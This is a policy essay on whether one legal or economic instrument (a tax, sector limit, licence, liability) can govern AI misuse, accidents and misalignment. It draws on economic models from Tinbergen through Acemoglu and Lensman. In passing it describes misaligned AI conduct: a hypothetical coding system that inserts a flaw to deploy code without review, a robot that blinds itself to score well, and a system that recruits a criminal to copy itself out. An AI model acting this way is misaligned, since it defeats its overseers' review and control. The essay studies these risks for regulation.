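# Regulating AI misuse, accidents and misalignment: can one policy instrument serve for all three?

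## What are misuse, accident and misalignment?

Artificial intelligence (AI) can cause harm because a person uses it to do harm, because it fails, or because it pursues a goal that nobody gave it. Researchers call these sources misuse, accident and misalignment. Governments already have several instruments for limiting harm from new technologies, including taxes, bans in particular sectors, licences and the duty to pay damages. The policy question is whether any one of these instruments can address all three sources, or whether each source needs its own. The answer depends largely on how the sources are distinguished, and researchers do this in different ways.

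Misuse is harm that a person deliberately causes with an AI system. A hacker who uses one to break into a water company's computers is misusing it.

An accident is unintended harm from a system that fails, or that someone has built or run badly, but that is not pursuing an unintended goal. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, gives the example of an AI agent (a system that takes actions as well as answering questions) running a power grid. The agent lacks the information that a transmission line needs maintenance, so it overloads the line and blacks out the area.

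Misalignment occurs when a system competently pursues a goal that neither its developer nor its user intended. The DeepMind paper gives a hypothetical example of a coding system that is rewarded in training for each change that goes live. It learns to get changes deployed, which is not quite the same as writing good code. Once its developers trust it and check it less, it slips in a flaw that lets it deploy later code without review. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, describes a similar but harmless case from an experiment. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot, then moved the coin. The agent ignored the coin and navigated competently to the old spot, because it had learned to reach that location rather than the coin.

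### What separates them for a regulator

In misuse, a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm, and that person is usually outside the company that built the model. In an accident, the harm is unintended, though someone decided how much to test the system and where to deploy it. In misalignment, the harmful act results from the system's own planning. Developers train the system but cannot fully predict or control the behaviour that training will produce.

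Penalties also work differently on each. Shah and colleagues point out that societies limit deliberate violence partly by preventing it, as when police intercept an attack, and partly by deterring it with the threat of prison. Firms that might cause accidents respond to the prospect of having to pay for them. It is doubtful that an AI system would respond to either threat. According to *Governing AI Agents* (2025), AI agents do not by default value money or personal freedom, so it is unclear how a fine or a prison term could deter them. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) adds that liability falls on the responsible person after the act and has not been shown to affect what the agent does next.

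There is a little experimental evidence that sanctions may not deter AI agents. In the simulated society of AI agents in *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), the median gap between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time. However, one agent, named Anchor, received 54 of the 57 sanctions and kept offending, so the result is close to a case study of a single agent, whose behaviour may have followed from the instructions in its prompt. *How to Count AIs* (2026) takes the opposing view that a competent agent will refrain from harm if the sanction, on balance, sets back its goal, provided the law can tell one AI from another and sanction the right one. This argument is sound if the authorities also know what the goal is, but with a misaligned system, people have got the goal wrong.

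The three also differ in when harm can start. Misuse becomes possible when an outsider buys access to a capable model, downloads it or steals it. Accidents mostly begin when someone starts using a system. A misaligned system can do damage earlier, during internal deployment (a developer's own use of a model, including tests, before or without public release). Harm has already occurred at that stage. During a test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although people have variously interpreted that event as misuse, an accident or misalignment.

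Published lists of AI risks focus mostly on deployed systems. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) gathered 1,725 risks from 74 published classifications. Of the risks they could sort, 62% arise after deployment and 13% before it; the rest span both periods or have no stated time. These figures count the risks listed and don't measure how likely or severe each one is. Slattery and colleagues warn that the emphasis on deployed systems may hide threats from development.

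### How researchers have drawn the lines

An early attempt, *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015), classified dangerous systems by when they became dangerous, before or after deployment, and by the cause: deliberate action, a mistake, the environment, or "independently", meaning from within the system itself.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), the technical paper that set much of the field's later agenda, used one word, "accidents", where that grid had several. It defined accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from poor design, and listed wrongly specified goals first. Its running example is an office cleaning robot. If its designers reward it for seeing no mess, the robot might disable its own vision. This is reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure while defeating its purpose. The same robot might also push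 a wet mop into an electrical outlet while trying out mopping strategies. On the definitions above, the blind robot is misaligned and the robot with the mop has had an accident. Amodei and colleagues had reason to group the two cases, because in both a designer intended one task and got something else.

The grouping hides from regulators that accidents of this kind and misalignment may follow opposite trends as models improve. Shah and colleagues expect better models to make fewer of these accidents, which come from a lack of skill or information. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites early evidence that more capable systems are more likely to discover unwanted behaviour that their training rewards by mistake. A government that waits for the technology to mature could therefore see fewer of these accidents but more misalignment.

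By 2019, people usually divided AI risks into misuse and accidents. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, accepted this division but argued that it focuses attention on the last step before the harm, whether a person misused the system or the system went wrong. They added what they called a structural perspective, which examines the incentives and competition around a technology. Their historical analogy is the First World War. On one reading, Europe's interlocking railway timetables forced all-or-nothing decisions about mobilisation and so helped bring on the war, even though the trains were neither misused nor faulty.

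Grace (2020), in *Misalignment and misuse*, distinguished the three categories by who wanted the bad outcome: the people involved, the AI, or nobody in charge. Shah and colleagues now use four areas, chosen because each calls for different countermeasures. In misuse the adversary is a human, and in misalignment it is the AI. Mistakes involve no adversary and happen because the world is complicated. Structural risks arise from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems, where changing one person's behaviour or one system's safety controls would not have prevented the harm.

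The *International AI Safety Report 2026* returns to a usage closer to that of 2016. It divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malfunctions are split into a section on ordinary unreliability and one on loss of control, which includes misalignment.

| Work | A person wants the harm | The system fails | The system pursues an unintended goal | Competition and incentives |
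|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and colleagues | outside its scope | accident | accident | outside its scope |
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | misuse | accident | accident | structure |
| Grace | misuse | accident | misalignment | no separate category |
| Shah and colleagues | misuse | mistake | misalignment | structural risk |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | malicious use | malfunction (reliability) | malfunction (loss of control) | no separate category |

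Most laws use the term "loss of control" where researchers say "misalignment". Loss of control means that a developer can no longer direct, correct or stop its system, and misalignment is one possible cause. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a person could also design or instruct a system to escape control. The cause would then be misuse.

The line between accident and misalignment is the hardest to draw. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a range from ordinary errors, such as a model stating something false, to a model exploiting a loophole or concealing information to achieve its goal. Shah and colleagues classify a harmful output by its cause. They call it misalignment if the cause lies in the system or its training, and a mistake if the cause lies in circumstances the system could not know about, as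 when it tells a joke about death to someone at a funeral. Their definition of misalignment is very wide and includes a loan-scoring program with a statistical bias against a minority. Under the narrower definition above, the harm from that program counts as an accident, because the program was badly built and pursues no goal of its own.

### Negligence and the pressure to compete

In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, AI researcher David Krueger (2023) argues that it is harmful to divide existential risk, the danger of human extinction or something comparable, into accident and misuse. Krueger thinks "misuse" suggests that someone wanted the catastrophe, which almost nobody does, while "accident" excuses developers by suggesting bad luck that no one could have foreseen. "A known side-effect is not an accident," Krueger wrote in the discussion that followed. Krueger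 expects a case between the two, in which companies know there is a danger, rationalise it, and go ahead because they gain while most of the risk falls on others. Economists call a harm an externality when it falls on other people and the party causing it does not pay for it.

Rohin Shah, later the first author of the DeepMind paper, replied that when a company puts a product on the market, "accident" implies that the company is at fault. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and blame Boeing for them. Shah thought "structural" sounded more like an excuse, because it implies that no particular person or firm was in the wrong. Krueger agreed that this was a good point, but worried that talk of accidents leads people to think developers need only be more careful, when the incentives push them towards less caution. Steven Byrnes, another participant, defended distinguishing outcomes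 that an AI's designers wanted from outcomes they did not, but agreed that misuse and accident do not cover every case. Byrnes gave the example of a war in which each side's AI does what its generals ask and the crossfire kills everyone.

Shah has the better argument about the word "accident". Courts and inquiries regularly assign blame for accidents, and the law distinguishes more degrees of blame than either term does. A participant in the discussion of *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, an essay on Zwetsloot and Dafoe's idea, listed these degrees: intent, a known side effect, recklessness (a known chance of harm), negligence (a chance the person should have known about) and pure accident. Here, "accident" covers everything on that scale below intent, unless an AI system is pursuing an unintended goal, and doesn't imply that no one is to blame.

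Krueger's point about competition holds despite the dispute over terms. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's best example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in early 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision, though better sensors would not have helped much. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched that braking off. They feared that an over-sensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit.

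*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) later treated the race between companies and between states as a distinct source of danger. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks over a five-year horizon. Competitive dynamics averaged 3.49 on a five-point severity scale, tied with dangerous capabilities for the highest score. These ratings are opinions, but they show that the concern extends well beyond Krueger.

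Even so, there is a good reason not to count structure as a fourth source of risk. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* treats it as a way of looking at any risk, and its examples cover all three sources. Pressure to publish can spread models that other people then misuse. Pressure to look good led to the Uber crash. Pressure to keep up with rivals could lead firms to hand more and more control to systems whose goals they have not checked. Because competition makes misuse, accidents and misalignment all more likely, an instrument that changes incentives is worth considering.

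### Mixed cases

Grace doubted that the three labels help much with real scenarios, and gave an example that fits all three. Bob runs a business and can buy an AI strategist that will make it thrive. He suspects that such systems will control everything in a few hundred years, but buys it anyway. Eventually the systems put all available resources into the nominal success of twenty-first-century firms. This is misalignment because the AI's values win, misuse because Bob chose knowingly, and an accident because the lawmakers who left the choice to him made an error.

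In a talk, *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, Richard Ngo proposed dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment. He argued that as AI systems become agents, misusing one will mostly mean sending it off to act by itself, so the two will look increasingly alike. This may well be right for the engineers who have to contain the agent, but it is less convincing for lawmakers, because misuse still involves a person who wanted the harm and can go to prison for it.

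Shah and colleagues give the mixed case of a misaligned system that recruits a criminal to help it copy itself out of its developer's computers, and they recommend applying the countermeasures for both misuse and misalignment. In the sections below, a mixed case likewise keeps all its labels, and an instrument is judged by which of the contributing causes it would have removed. Where a single label is needed, it depends on whose aim the harmful act served. The harm is misuse if the act served a person's aim, misalignment if it served an unintended goal of the system, and an accident if it served no one's aim. A developer's carelessness is a separate finding that can accompany any of the three. Under this rule, Bob's case counts as misalignment, but a charge on buying the system would have affected Bob, and a permit requirement for selling it would have affected its maker.

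### The instruments, and when they act

Six instruments recur in proposals for governing AI.

- An adoption tax is a charge on firms that start using a new technology, set to reflect the harm they would otherwise ignore.
- A sector limit bars or delays the use of a technology in named sectors, such as the command of nuclear weapons.
- A licence is official permission that a developer must obtain before training, using or releasing a model.
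- Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm after it has happened.
- A reporting duty obliges a developer to tell an authority about specified incidents or test results.
- An access restriction confines a model, or its most dangerous abilities, to approved users and uses.

The tax, the sector limit, the licence and the access restriction all apply before harm occurs, so they can prevent a disaster that no one could afford to compensate. But they require officials to judge a danger in advance, often with little evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the evidence dilemma. Governments may entrench measures that do not work if they act early, or leave people exposed if they wait. Zwetsloot and Dafoe say the usual obstacle to such rules within a country is that the regulator has too little money and expertise.

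Liability applies after harm occurs, but most of its value comes earlier, because a firm that expects to pay for harm will take more care to prevent it. This works only if someone can trace the harm to the firm, the firm can pay, and its decision-makers mind paying. Tracing is already difficult when several AI agents act together and no one can establish when or how the failure occurred. A reporting duty belongs partly to both groups, because an incident or test result triggers it, but its benefit is in preventing further incidents.

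Later rules cannot reverse some decisions. Once a developer publishes an open-weight model, whose learned parameters anyone can download, run and alter, no authority can recall it. Even a rule that applies before harm occurs can start too late. If developers need a licence only to release a model, they can still deploy it internally without one. Requiring a licence for training would cover such models.

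## What decides whether a tax, a ban, a licence or liability fits a risk?

A rule that takes effect early enough can still be the wrong kind. Economists and lawyers have long studied when a government should charge for a harmful activity, when it should limit the activity, and when it can leave the matter to the courts. They were mostly thinking of factories, car thieves and dishonest accountants, but their reasoning also applies to AI because it depends on general features of a risk, such as who understands it and whether the person responsible could pay for the damage.

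### How many instruments a government needs

In the early 1950s, the economist Jan Tinbergen set out the rule that a government with several independent targets needs at least as many independent policy instruments. A target is a goal with a fixed value, such as a certain level of employment, and an instrument is anything the government can set, such as a tax rate. Tinbergen described the economy as a system of equations, which generally has no solution if there are fewer instruments than targets.

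Suppose each percentage point of an adoption tax reduces yearly harm from accidents by $2 million and yearly harm from misuse by $1 million. The government wants to cut accident harm by exactly $10 million and misuse harm by exactly $8 million. The first target requires a 5% tax and the second an 8% tax, so no single rate meets both targets. The government can meet both by setting the tax at 5%, which removes $5 million of misuse harm, and adding an instrument that affects only misuse, such as an access restriction, to remove the other $3 million. A second tax that also reduced accident harm twice as much as misuse harm would not help, because the two taxes together would still reduce the harms in that ratio.

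One instrument is enough, however, when it affects several targets in the proportions the government wants. If the misuse target had been $5 million, the 5% tax would have met both targets. This is often possible when the harms have a common cause. Delaying the training of a more capable model postpones any misuse, accidents and misalignment that model would bring. Good security around a model's parameters keeps thieves from misusing them and makes it harder for a misaligned model to copy itself to outside computers.

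Governments also usually want to keep harm below a ceiling rather than at an exact level. In that case a tax of 8% meets both of the original targets, although it cuts accident harm by $16 million when $10 million would have been enough, and it discourages some worthwhile uses of AI. So Tinbergen's rule does not prove that three sources of harm need three instruments, but it does mean that a government with a single instrument will usually control one of the harms too much or another too little.

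Misuse, accidents and misalignment will remain separate problems for policy even if engineering improves. *Aligned with Whom* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes direct alignment, where an AI system pursues its operator's goals, from social alignment, where its goals take account of everyone it affects. In one of the paper's examples, Ted builds a program to screen résumés and leaves out race to avoid bias, but the program infers race from names and addresses. In another, Mark builds a recommendation system to keep people on a social network, finds that it is increasing political polarisation, and carries on. Neither wanted the harm, so both cases count as accidents. But Ted would welcome help, while Mark profits from leaving the system alone and will probably change it only if a rule or a charge gives him a reason to. The conflict between the operator's goals and society's is sharper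 in misuse, because a criminal operator wants a system that carries out his wishes perfectly.

### When liability is enough

Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983) identifies four factors that decide whether liability or regulation controls a risk better: whether private parties or the authorities know more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the full harm, whether victims would sue, and how much each system costs to administer.

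Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, then worked out how knowledge, assets and lawsuits interact. Let x be what a firm spends on care, p(x) the probability of an accident, which falls as x rises, and h the harm an accident would do. Society does best when the firm minimises

x + p(x) × h.

A firm that faces only liability minimises

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y),

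where q is the probability that victims sue and y is the firm's assets. The firm ignores any harm beyond what it owns and discounts the rest by its chance of escaping a lawsuit.

Liability can leave a firm spending too little on care if it can't pay for all the harm it causes or might not be sued. Suppose, hypothetically, that a firm spending x million dollars on care has an accident with probability 1/(1 + x), and that the accident would do $100 million of harm. Spending $9 million minimises the total of care and expected harm, and brings the probability down to 10%. But if the firm can pay at most $50 million in damages and victims sue only half the time, it expects an accident to cost it $25 million. It therefore spends only $4 million on care, which leaves the probability of an accident at 20%.

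A regulator could require $9 million of care from every firm, but firms differ in ways it cannot see. If half the firms could do $196 million of harm and the other half only $4 million, the dangerous firms should spend $13 million each and the safe ones $1 million. A regulator that cannot tell them apart has to set one standard for the average risk, which is again $9 million. That is too much for the safe firms and too little for the dangerous ones. Counting both care and expected harm, the average cost per firm is $19 million under the standard, against $15 million if every firm took ideal care. Liability would achieve the ideal $15 million if victims always sued and firms could always pay. With the weaker incentives described above, liability costs about $23 million per firm, which is worse than the standard.

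Shavell found that combining liability with a regulatory standard is often better than using either alone. Liability leads the more dangerous firms to do more than the minimum, so the regulator can set a lower minimum for everyone else. But liability adds nothing if firms expect to pay for too little of the harm. In the example, the threat of a lawsuit would lead a firm to spend at most $4 million on care, and the standard already requires $9 million.

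Liability has a built-in advantage in administrative cost. Shavell, in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, points out that courts examine a firm's conduct only after it has caused harm, while inspectors must check firms whether or not they have caused any. Courts therefore have fewer cases to examine and can look at each more closely.

Liability suits ordinary AI accidents fairly well on all four tests. The firm that builds or runs a system usually knows it better than any official, victims can often find the firm, and the firm can often pay, although court rulings and insurers' willingness to provide cover will determine how far this holds in practice. Liability fits misuse badly if it falls only on the attacker. Someone who uses a model to shut down a hospital's computers understands the danger but hides from the victims and may have little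 money to pay them.

Misalignment is a problem for Shavell's theory. His basic model assumes that each firm knows how much harm it might do. In an extension, the regulator knows something about the danger that the firms do not, and a safety standard corrects for firms that underestimate it. With a misaligned system, the developer and the regulator may both be unaware of the danger, because a system that has learned the wrong goal can behave well until circumstances change. Neither damages nor a safety standard is then likely to produce the right amount of care. This is a good reason to require testing and reporting, and to restrict what developers may do until the results are in.

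### When a limit beats a price

Regulation can set a price, such as a tax on each unit of pollution, or a quantity, such as a cap on emissions. A sector limit and a licence that requires a fixed level of safety both set quantities. *Prices vs. Quantities*, a 1974 paper by the economist Martin Weitzman, examines when each works better. If the regulator knew everything, the two would work equally well, because for any limit there is a price that makes firms choose the same amount. They differ because the regulator does not know how much safety will cost. If firms find that safety is expensive, they supply less of it under a price, but under a limit they must supply the same amount and bear the higher cost.

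Weitzman derived a formula for how much better a price performs:

gain from a price over a limit = variance × (B″ + C″) / (2C″²).

The variance measures the regulator's uncertainty about the cost of a little more safety. C″ is how fast that cost rises as firms do more. B″ is how fast the benefit of a little more safety changes as safety increases, and it is negative because each extra unit is worth less than the last. If the variance and C″ are both 1 and B″ is −0.5, the gain is (−0.5 + 1)/2 = +0.25, so the price is better. If B″ is −3 instead, the gain is (−3 + 1)/2 = −1, so the limit is better.

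Each result is the sum of two effects. A price lets firms save money by doing less when safety is expensive and more when it is cheap, and this flexibility adds 0.5 in both examples. But a price also makes the amount of safety unpredictable. When B″ is −0.5, the benefit curve is nearly straight, so the gain from a year with too much safety almost offsets the harm from a year with too little, and the unpredictability subtracts only 0.25. When B″ is −3, a shortfall does much more damage than an equal surplus prevents, and the unpredictability subtracts 1.5. So if harm rises steeply once safety falls below some point, the regulator should fix the amount of safety and let the cost vary.

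Weitzman's example is a rescue operation that needs a certain number of aircraft. Offering a price per flight would attract the cheapest planes, but it might attract too few, and people would then die. Ordering airlines to supply the planes is inefficient but still preferable.

Uncertainty about the harm does not affect the formula's result, so not knowing how dangerous AI is does not by itself favour a limit or a tax. The exception is when safety costs most in the situations where it is most needed. A tax then leads firms to cut back on safety in those situations, which favours a limit. This may well be true of the most capable models, since they are probably both the most dangerous and the hardest to make safe.

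A tax works better when many independent firms have different costs, because a single price leads those that can provide safety cheaply to provide more of it. This supports taxing the thousands of businesses that adopt AI, and the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman have modelled such a tax. The argument is much weaker for the few developers of frontier models (general-purpose models at or near the most capable of their time), who use similar methods and probably face similar costs.

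Regulators also can't put a price on something they can't measure. Weitzman gives the example of open-pit mines that leak pollutants into the ground. Nobody can measure the leak, but an inspector can easily check whether the mine has installed the right equipment. Similarly, an official can check that an AI developer ran a required test, but can't measure a model's danger in units that could be taxed.

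*Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions* (Weitzman, 2019) extends the comparison to several jurisdictions whose pollution affects one another. Each should still choose between prices and quantities by the slopes of its own costs and benefits, as long as the uncertainties in different places are independent. That condition is doubtful for AI because the same few developers sell to most of the world.

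How steeply damage rises with each additional case depends more on how severe the harm could be than on its source. Each additional case of AI-assisted petty fraud does roughly the same damage, and the same is true of most everyday malfunctions, so a price is reasonable if someone can collect it. A limit is better where damage could rise steeply, as with an engineered epidemic, a collapsing power grid or a system that its developers can no longer stop. Weitzman's formula is only a rough guide to such catastrophes, since he derived it for small uncertainties around a planned level.

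### What punishment can deter

Taxes and damages work on people who can pay them, but criminal law has to deal with many who cannot. Gary Becker (1968), another economist, proposed treating offenders as people who weigh the gain from a crime against the expected loss, which is roughly the probability of punishment multiplied by its severity.

Suppose an act does $100 million of harm and there is a one-in-ten chance that a court will hold anyone responsible. The sanction has to be $1 billion for the expected penalty to equal the harm. Few injurers can pay that. A firm worth $200 million can lose only $200 million, so its expected loss is $20 million, a fifth of the harm. The largest technology companies could pay $1 billion, but a $100 billion disaster would require a $1 trillion sanction at the same odds.

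Governments often combine harsh punishments with weak enforcement. Becker thought one reason was that raising the penalty looks cheaper than catching more people, which requires spending on police and courts. But judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment seems excessive. Becker also cites studies of seven felonies in the United States in which the probability of punishment usually affected the number of offences more than the severity did. This suggests that money spent on tracing attackers would deter AI misuse more than longer sentences would.

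Becker's analysis also helps explain why governments tax some harmful activities and forbid others. Driving a delivery van sometimes injures people but is useful, so the aim is to have the right amount of it, done carefully. When an act always harms others more than it benefits the person who does it, the right amount is zero, or as close to zero as enforcement can reasonably get. Most accidents with AI come from useful activities, which a tax or liability can make safer. Serious misuse, such as using AI to poison a reservoir, belongs with the acts that governments forbid. Becker preferred fines wherever they are feasible, because a fine only transfers money while a prison uses up guards, buildings and the prisoner's time. But prison may be the only effective penalty for an attacker with no money.

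Becker concludes that when punishment is costly to society, it should be milder for offenders who respond very little to penalties, such as people who act on impulse or are insane. The same reasoning applies to punishing an AI system, at least until someone shows that the threat changes what it does. Korinek and Balwit explain that standard economic tools fit AI badly. Economists usually take an agent's goals as given and look for rewards and penalties that will make it behave, whereas the problem with AI is to give the agent the right goals. A penalty for misalignment therefore has to fall on the developer, who can respond by spending more on safety but cannot be sure that the spending will work.

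### When to put the duty on someone else

A wrongdoer whom the law can't reach or deter may still need other people's help. In *Gatekeepers*, the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman (1986) asked when the law should impose liability on people who might be able to prevent misconduct but are not its main perpetrators or beneficiaries. He called this gatekeeper liability when such people can disrupt the misconduct by refusing to cooperate. For example, an accountant can refuse to approve a fraudulent client's books, and an employer can refuse to hire someone who has no right to work. In most settings, this liability supplements punishment of the wrongdoer.

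A gatekeeper is useful only if it can recognise misconduct at a reasonable cost and the wrongdoer cannot simply go elsewhere. A company that offers a model over the internet can police some kinds of misuse fairly well, since it can inspect requests and close accounts. But it will sometimes misjudge users, and if it pays heavily for helping a poisoner but loses only a subscription by refusing a toxicologist, it will tend to refuse both. An attacker can also go elsewhere if an open-weight model of similar ability is available to download, so any duty covering open-weight models has to apply to the decision to publish them.

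Lawmakers can also require gatekeepers to report suspected wrongdoing to regulators without requiring them to stop it. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (2017), from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, discusses a proposal for such a duty, which was inspired by the rules against money laundering and would add to gatekeepers' existing liability. Reporting is easier to demand of a company that has only a suspicion, and it works if the authorities have time to act. They may have time when someone spends months planning an attack with a model's help, but probably not when an AI agent does its damage in an afternoon.

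For misalignment, there is often no gatekeeper. The developer could switch the system off, but it also hopes to profit from it, so it does not fit Kraakman's description. When the developer deploys a system internally, it does not need the cooperation of customers or distributors. It may rent computers from another company, but that company may see little of what the model is doing. A licence requirement gives the gatekeeper's role to an official.

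The table applies these tests to a typical serious case of each source of risk. The entries are judgements, and an unusual case could change several of them.

| Test | Misuse | Accident | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can it share an instrument with the others? (Tinbergen) | Partly: delays and security help, but prison deters only people | Partly: delays and testing help | Partly: delays, security and testing help |
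| Who knows the risk? (Shavell) | The attacker knows the plan; the developer may know what the model can do | Usually the firm that builds or runs the system | Possibly nobody |
| Can the injurer pay? (Shavell) | Rarely | Often, except after a disaster | The developer can pay for limited harm, but not for a catastrophe |
| Is a lawsuit likely? (Shavell) | Unlikely against a hidden attacker | Likely if one firm ran the system | Uncertain, since the cause may be hard to prove |
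| What does control cost to administer? (Shavell) | A lot, because police must find attackers | Little under liability; a lot if officials inspect every user | There are few developers to inspect, but inspectors need rare expertise |
| Does damage rise steeply? (Weitzman) | Yes for weapons, no for petty fraud | Usually not, but yes for systems such as power grids | Yes, if people lose control of the system |
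| Does punishment deter? (Becker) | Some attackers, if the chance of capture is high enough | Yes, if the firm can pay | Probably not the system; the developer in part |
| Is there a gatekeeper? (Kraakman) | Yes for a model offered online, no for an open-weight model | Seldom needed | Usually none during internal deployment |
| Instrument that fits best | Access restrictions and criminal law | Liability, with minimum standards where damage could be severe | Limits or a licence before training and internal deployment |

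## Can an adoption tax or a sector limit cover all three?

An adoption tax and a sector limit both slow the use of a technology. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, analyse both with AI in mind. They find that a tax set separately for each sector could in theory produce the best pace of adoption, and that delaying adoption in the most dangerous sectors is a less precise alternative. Their theory covers harm caused by firms' use of AI, which includes most accidents but only some misuse and some misalignment.

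### How the model works

The model's economy has many sectors, each of which uses an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. In the main example, the old technology's quality grows by 2% a year and the new one's by either 2.6% or 3.8%. Both start at the same quality, so a firm that switches early gains almost nothing at first.

The new technology may also turn out to have many harmful uses, which Acemoglu and Lensman call a disaster. Five quantities describe the danger.

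- μ is the probability that the technology is dangerous, so that a disaster will happen sooner or later. It starts at 20%. Experts in a survey had given a median of about 10% for existential risk from AI, and the economists doubled this to allow for lesser harms.
- λ is the rate at which the disaster arrives if the technology is dangerous. It is 0.05 a year, which means an average wait of 20 years.
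- η is the probability that a sector using the new technology when disaster strikes cannot go back to the old one. It is 0.5. Schools are a possible example, since it may be impossible to withdraw language models from them even after it becomes clear that they harm learning.
- δ is the yearly damage that a sector does to society if it goes on using the new technology after the disaster. It ranges from one to five times the sector's output.
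- γ is the part of that damage that the firms in the sector suffer themselves. In the example it is the square root of δ, so firms that do damage worth four times their output bear twice their output and ignore the rest.

Society learns about the danger by waiting. If the technology were dangerous, there would be a 63% chance of a disaster within 20 years, so 20 years without one are good evidence that it is safe. They lower μ, the probability that the technology is dangerous, from 20% to about 8%.

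A planner who cared about everyone would switch a sector to the new technology once the extra output outweighed the expected loss from being stuck with it after a disaster. The least harmful sectors would switch first, and the rest would follow as confidence grew. A faster-growing technology should be adopted earlier but take longer to spread. The switch would take about 40 years if the technology grew by 2.6% a year and almost 60 years if it grew by 3.8%. No sector should switch for about the first 18 years in the slower case, or the first nine in the faster one.

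This odd result has two causes. The damage grows with the technology's quality, so a technology that improves faster also does more harm to anyone who can't stop using it. And when the technology improves quickly, most of the benefits lie far in the future, so a few years' delay loses relatively little. The result depends on the first cause. When Acemoglu and Lensman keep the damage fixed as quality rises, in an online appendix, they find that the economy should adopt much sooner, and sooner still if the technology improves faster.

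Unregulated firms switch too quickly because they ignore part of the damage. In the slower case, they would all have switched by about year 30, whereas the planner would wait until about year 43.

### How large the tax would be

The tax that corrects this charges each sector for the expected damage that its firms ignore:

τ = μ × λ × η × (δ − γ) × Q / (ρ − g).

Here Q is the quality of the new technology, which in the example equals the output of a sector that uses it. ρ is the rate at which society discounts the future, 4% a year, and g is the new technology's growth rate.

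In a sector where δ is 2 and growth is 2.6%, firms would bear damage of 1.41 times their output and ignore the other 0.59. The ignored damage would recur every year and grow with the technology, so its total value is 0.59 / (0.04 − 0.026), or about 42 years' worth of current output. The chance of a disaster in the first year is 0.2 × 0.05, or 1%, and the chance of a disaster that leaves the sector unable to switch back is half that, or 0.5%. The tax is 0.5% of 42, or about 21% of the sector's output each year. In the most harmful sector, where δ is 5, the same steps give a tax of 99%.

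After 20 quiet years the 21% has fallen to about 9%, because μ has fallen. The tax eventually falls toward zero only if people grow confident faster than the potential damage increases, which requires λ to be larger than g.

Firms would seldom pay the opening rates, because the tax is meant to make them wait, and a rate of 99% of output is in effect a temporary ban. In the sector where δ is 2, they would switch in about year 23 without a tax and about year 29 with one, when the rate is about 6%. In the most harmful sector, the tax delays the switch from about year 30 to year 43, when the rate is about 14%.

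The figures are very sensitive to the assumptions. If the technology grows by 3.8% instead of 2.6%, ρ − g shrinks from 0.014 to 0.002 and every rate becomes seven times as high, so the 21% rises to 146%. Nobody can forecast the growth of AI that precisely, and Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge huge uncertainty about all the main parameters. The formula is therefore more useful for showing what should raise or lower a tax than for choosing a rate.

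### Why a single rate may fail

A government would have to know δ and γ for every sector to set these rates. A uniform tax would be simpler and could delay adoption in every sector, but Acemoglu and Lensman prove that it cannot change the order in which sectors adopt. The firms with the least to lose from a disaster always switch first.

That is harmless if the sectors that could do the most damage also have the most to lose. This is true in the example, where γ rises with δ, so a uniform tax that changed over time would be enough. It is a problem when firms can do great damage while losing little themselves. The economists mention disinformation on social media, which might be disastrous for democracy and still profitable for the platforms.

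Suppose platforms could do damage worth five times their output but would bear only one-fifth of it, an amount equal to their output. Hospitals could do damage worth twice their output but would bear nearly all of it, 1.9 times their output, because injured patients would sue. Society would want hospitals to adopt AI first. Under any uniform tax, platforms would adopt first because they would bear less damage relative to their output. Correcting the order through taxes would require separate initial rates of about 143% of output for platforms and 4% for hospitals.

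A sector limit can also change the order in which sectors adopt. In the version that Acemoglu and Lensman study, which they call a regulatory sandbox, sectors below some level of potential damage may adopt whenever they like, and the others must wait until a set date. They prove that some policy of this kind improves on doing nothing, as long as firms ignore part of the damage in every sector.

The proof starts with the first harmful firm that is about to switch to the new technology. The firm has only just come to prefer it, so it loses almost nothing by waiting a little longer, while society, which also bears the risk that the firm ignores, gains from the wait. A short delay is therefore worthwhile, but the proof doesn't establish how long it should be, and a delay that lasts too long reduces output by more than it reduces damage. A uniform tax combined with a sandbox does better than either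 alone. The economists see their results as support for the EU's approach of regulating a list of high-risk uses more strictly, provided the list changes as AI improves and people learn more about the risks.

### Which harms depend on adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman describe the risk as misuse, but the mathematics would be the same if an accident or a misaligned system caused the disaster. The key assumption is that damage occurs only in sectors that use the technology. If no sector adopts it, there is no damage or tax revenue in the model.

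Accidents fit this assumption best. A power company's AI can overload a transmission line only if the company has put it in charge of the grid, so a tax or a limit applies to the decision that creates the risk. The company is an established business that a tax office can find, and the potential damage depends largely on the sector, since a mistake on a power grid is worse than one in an advertisement.

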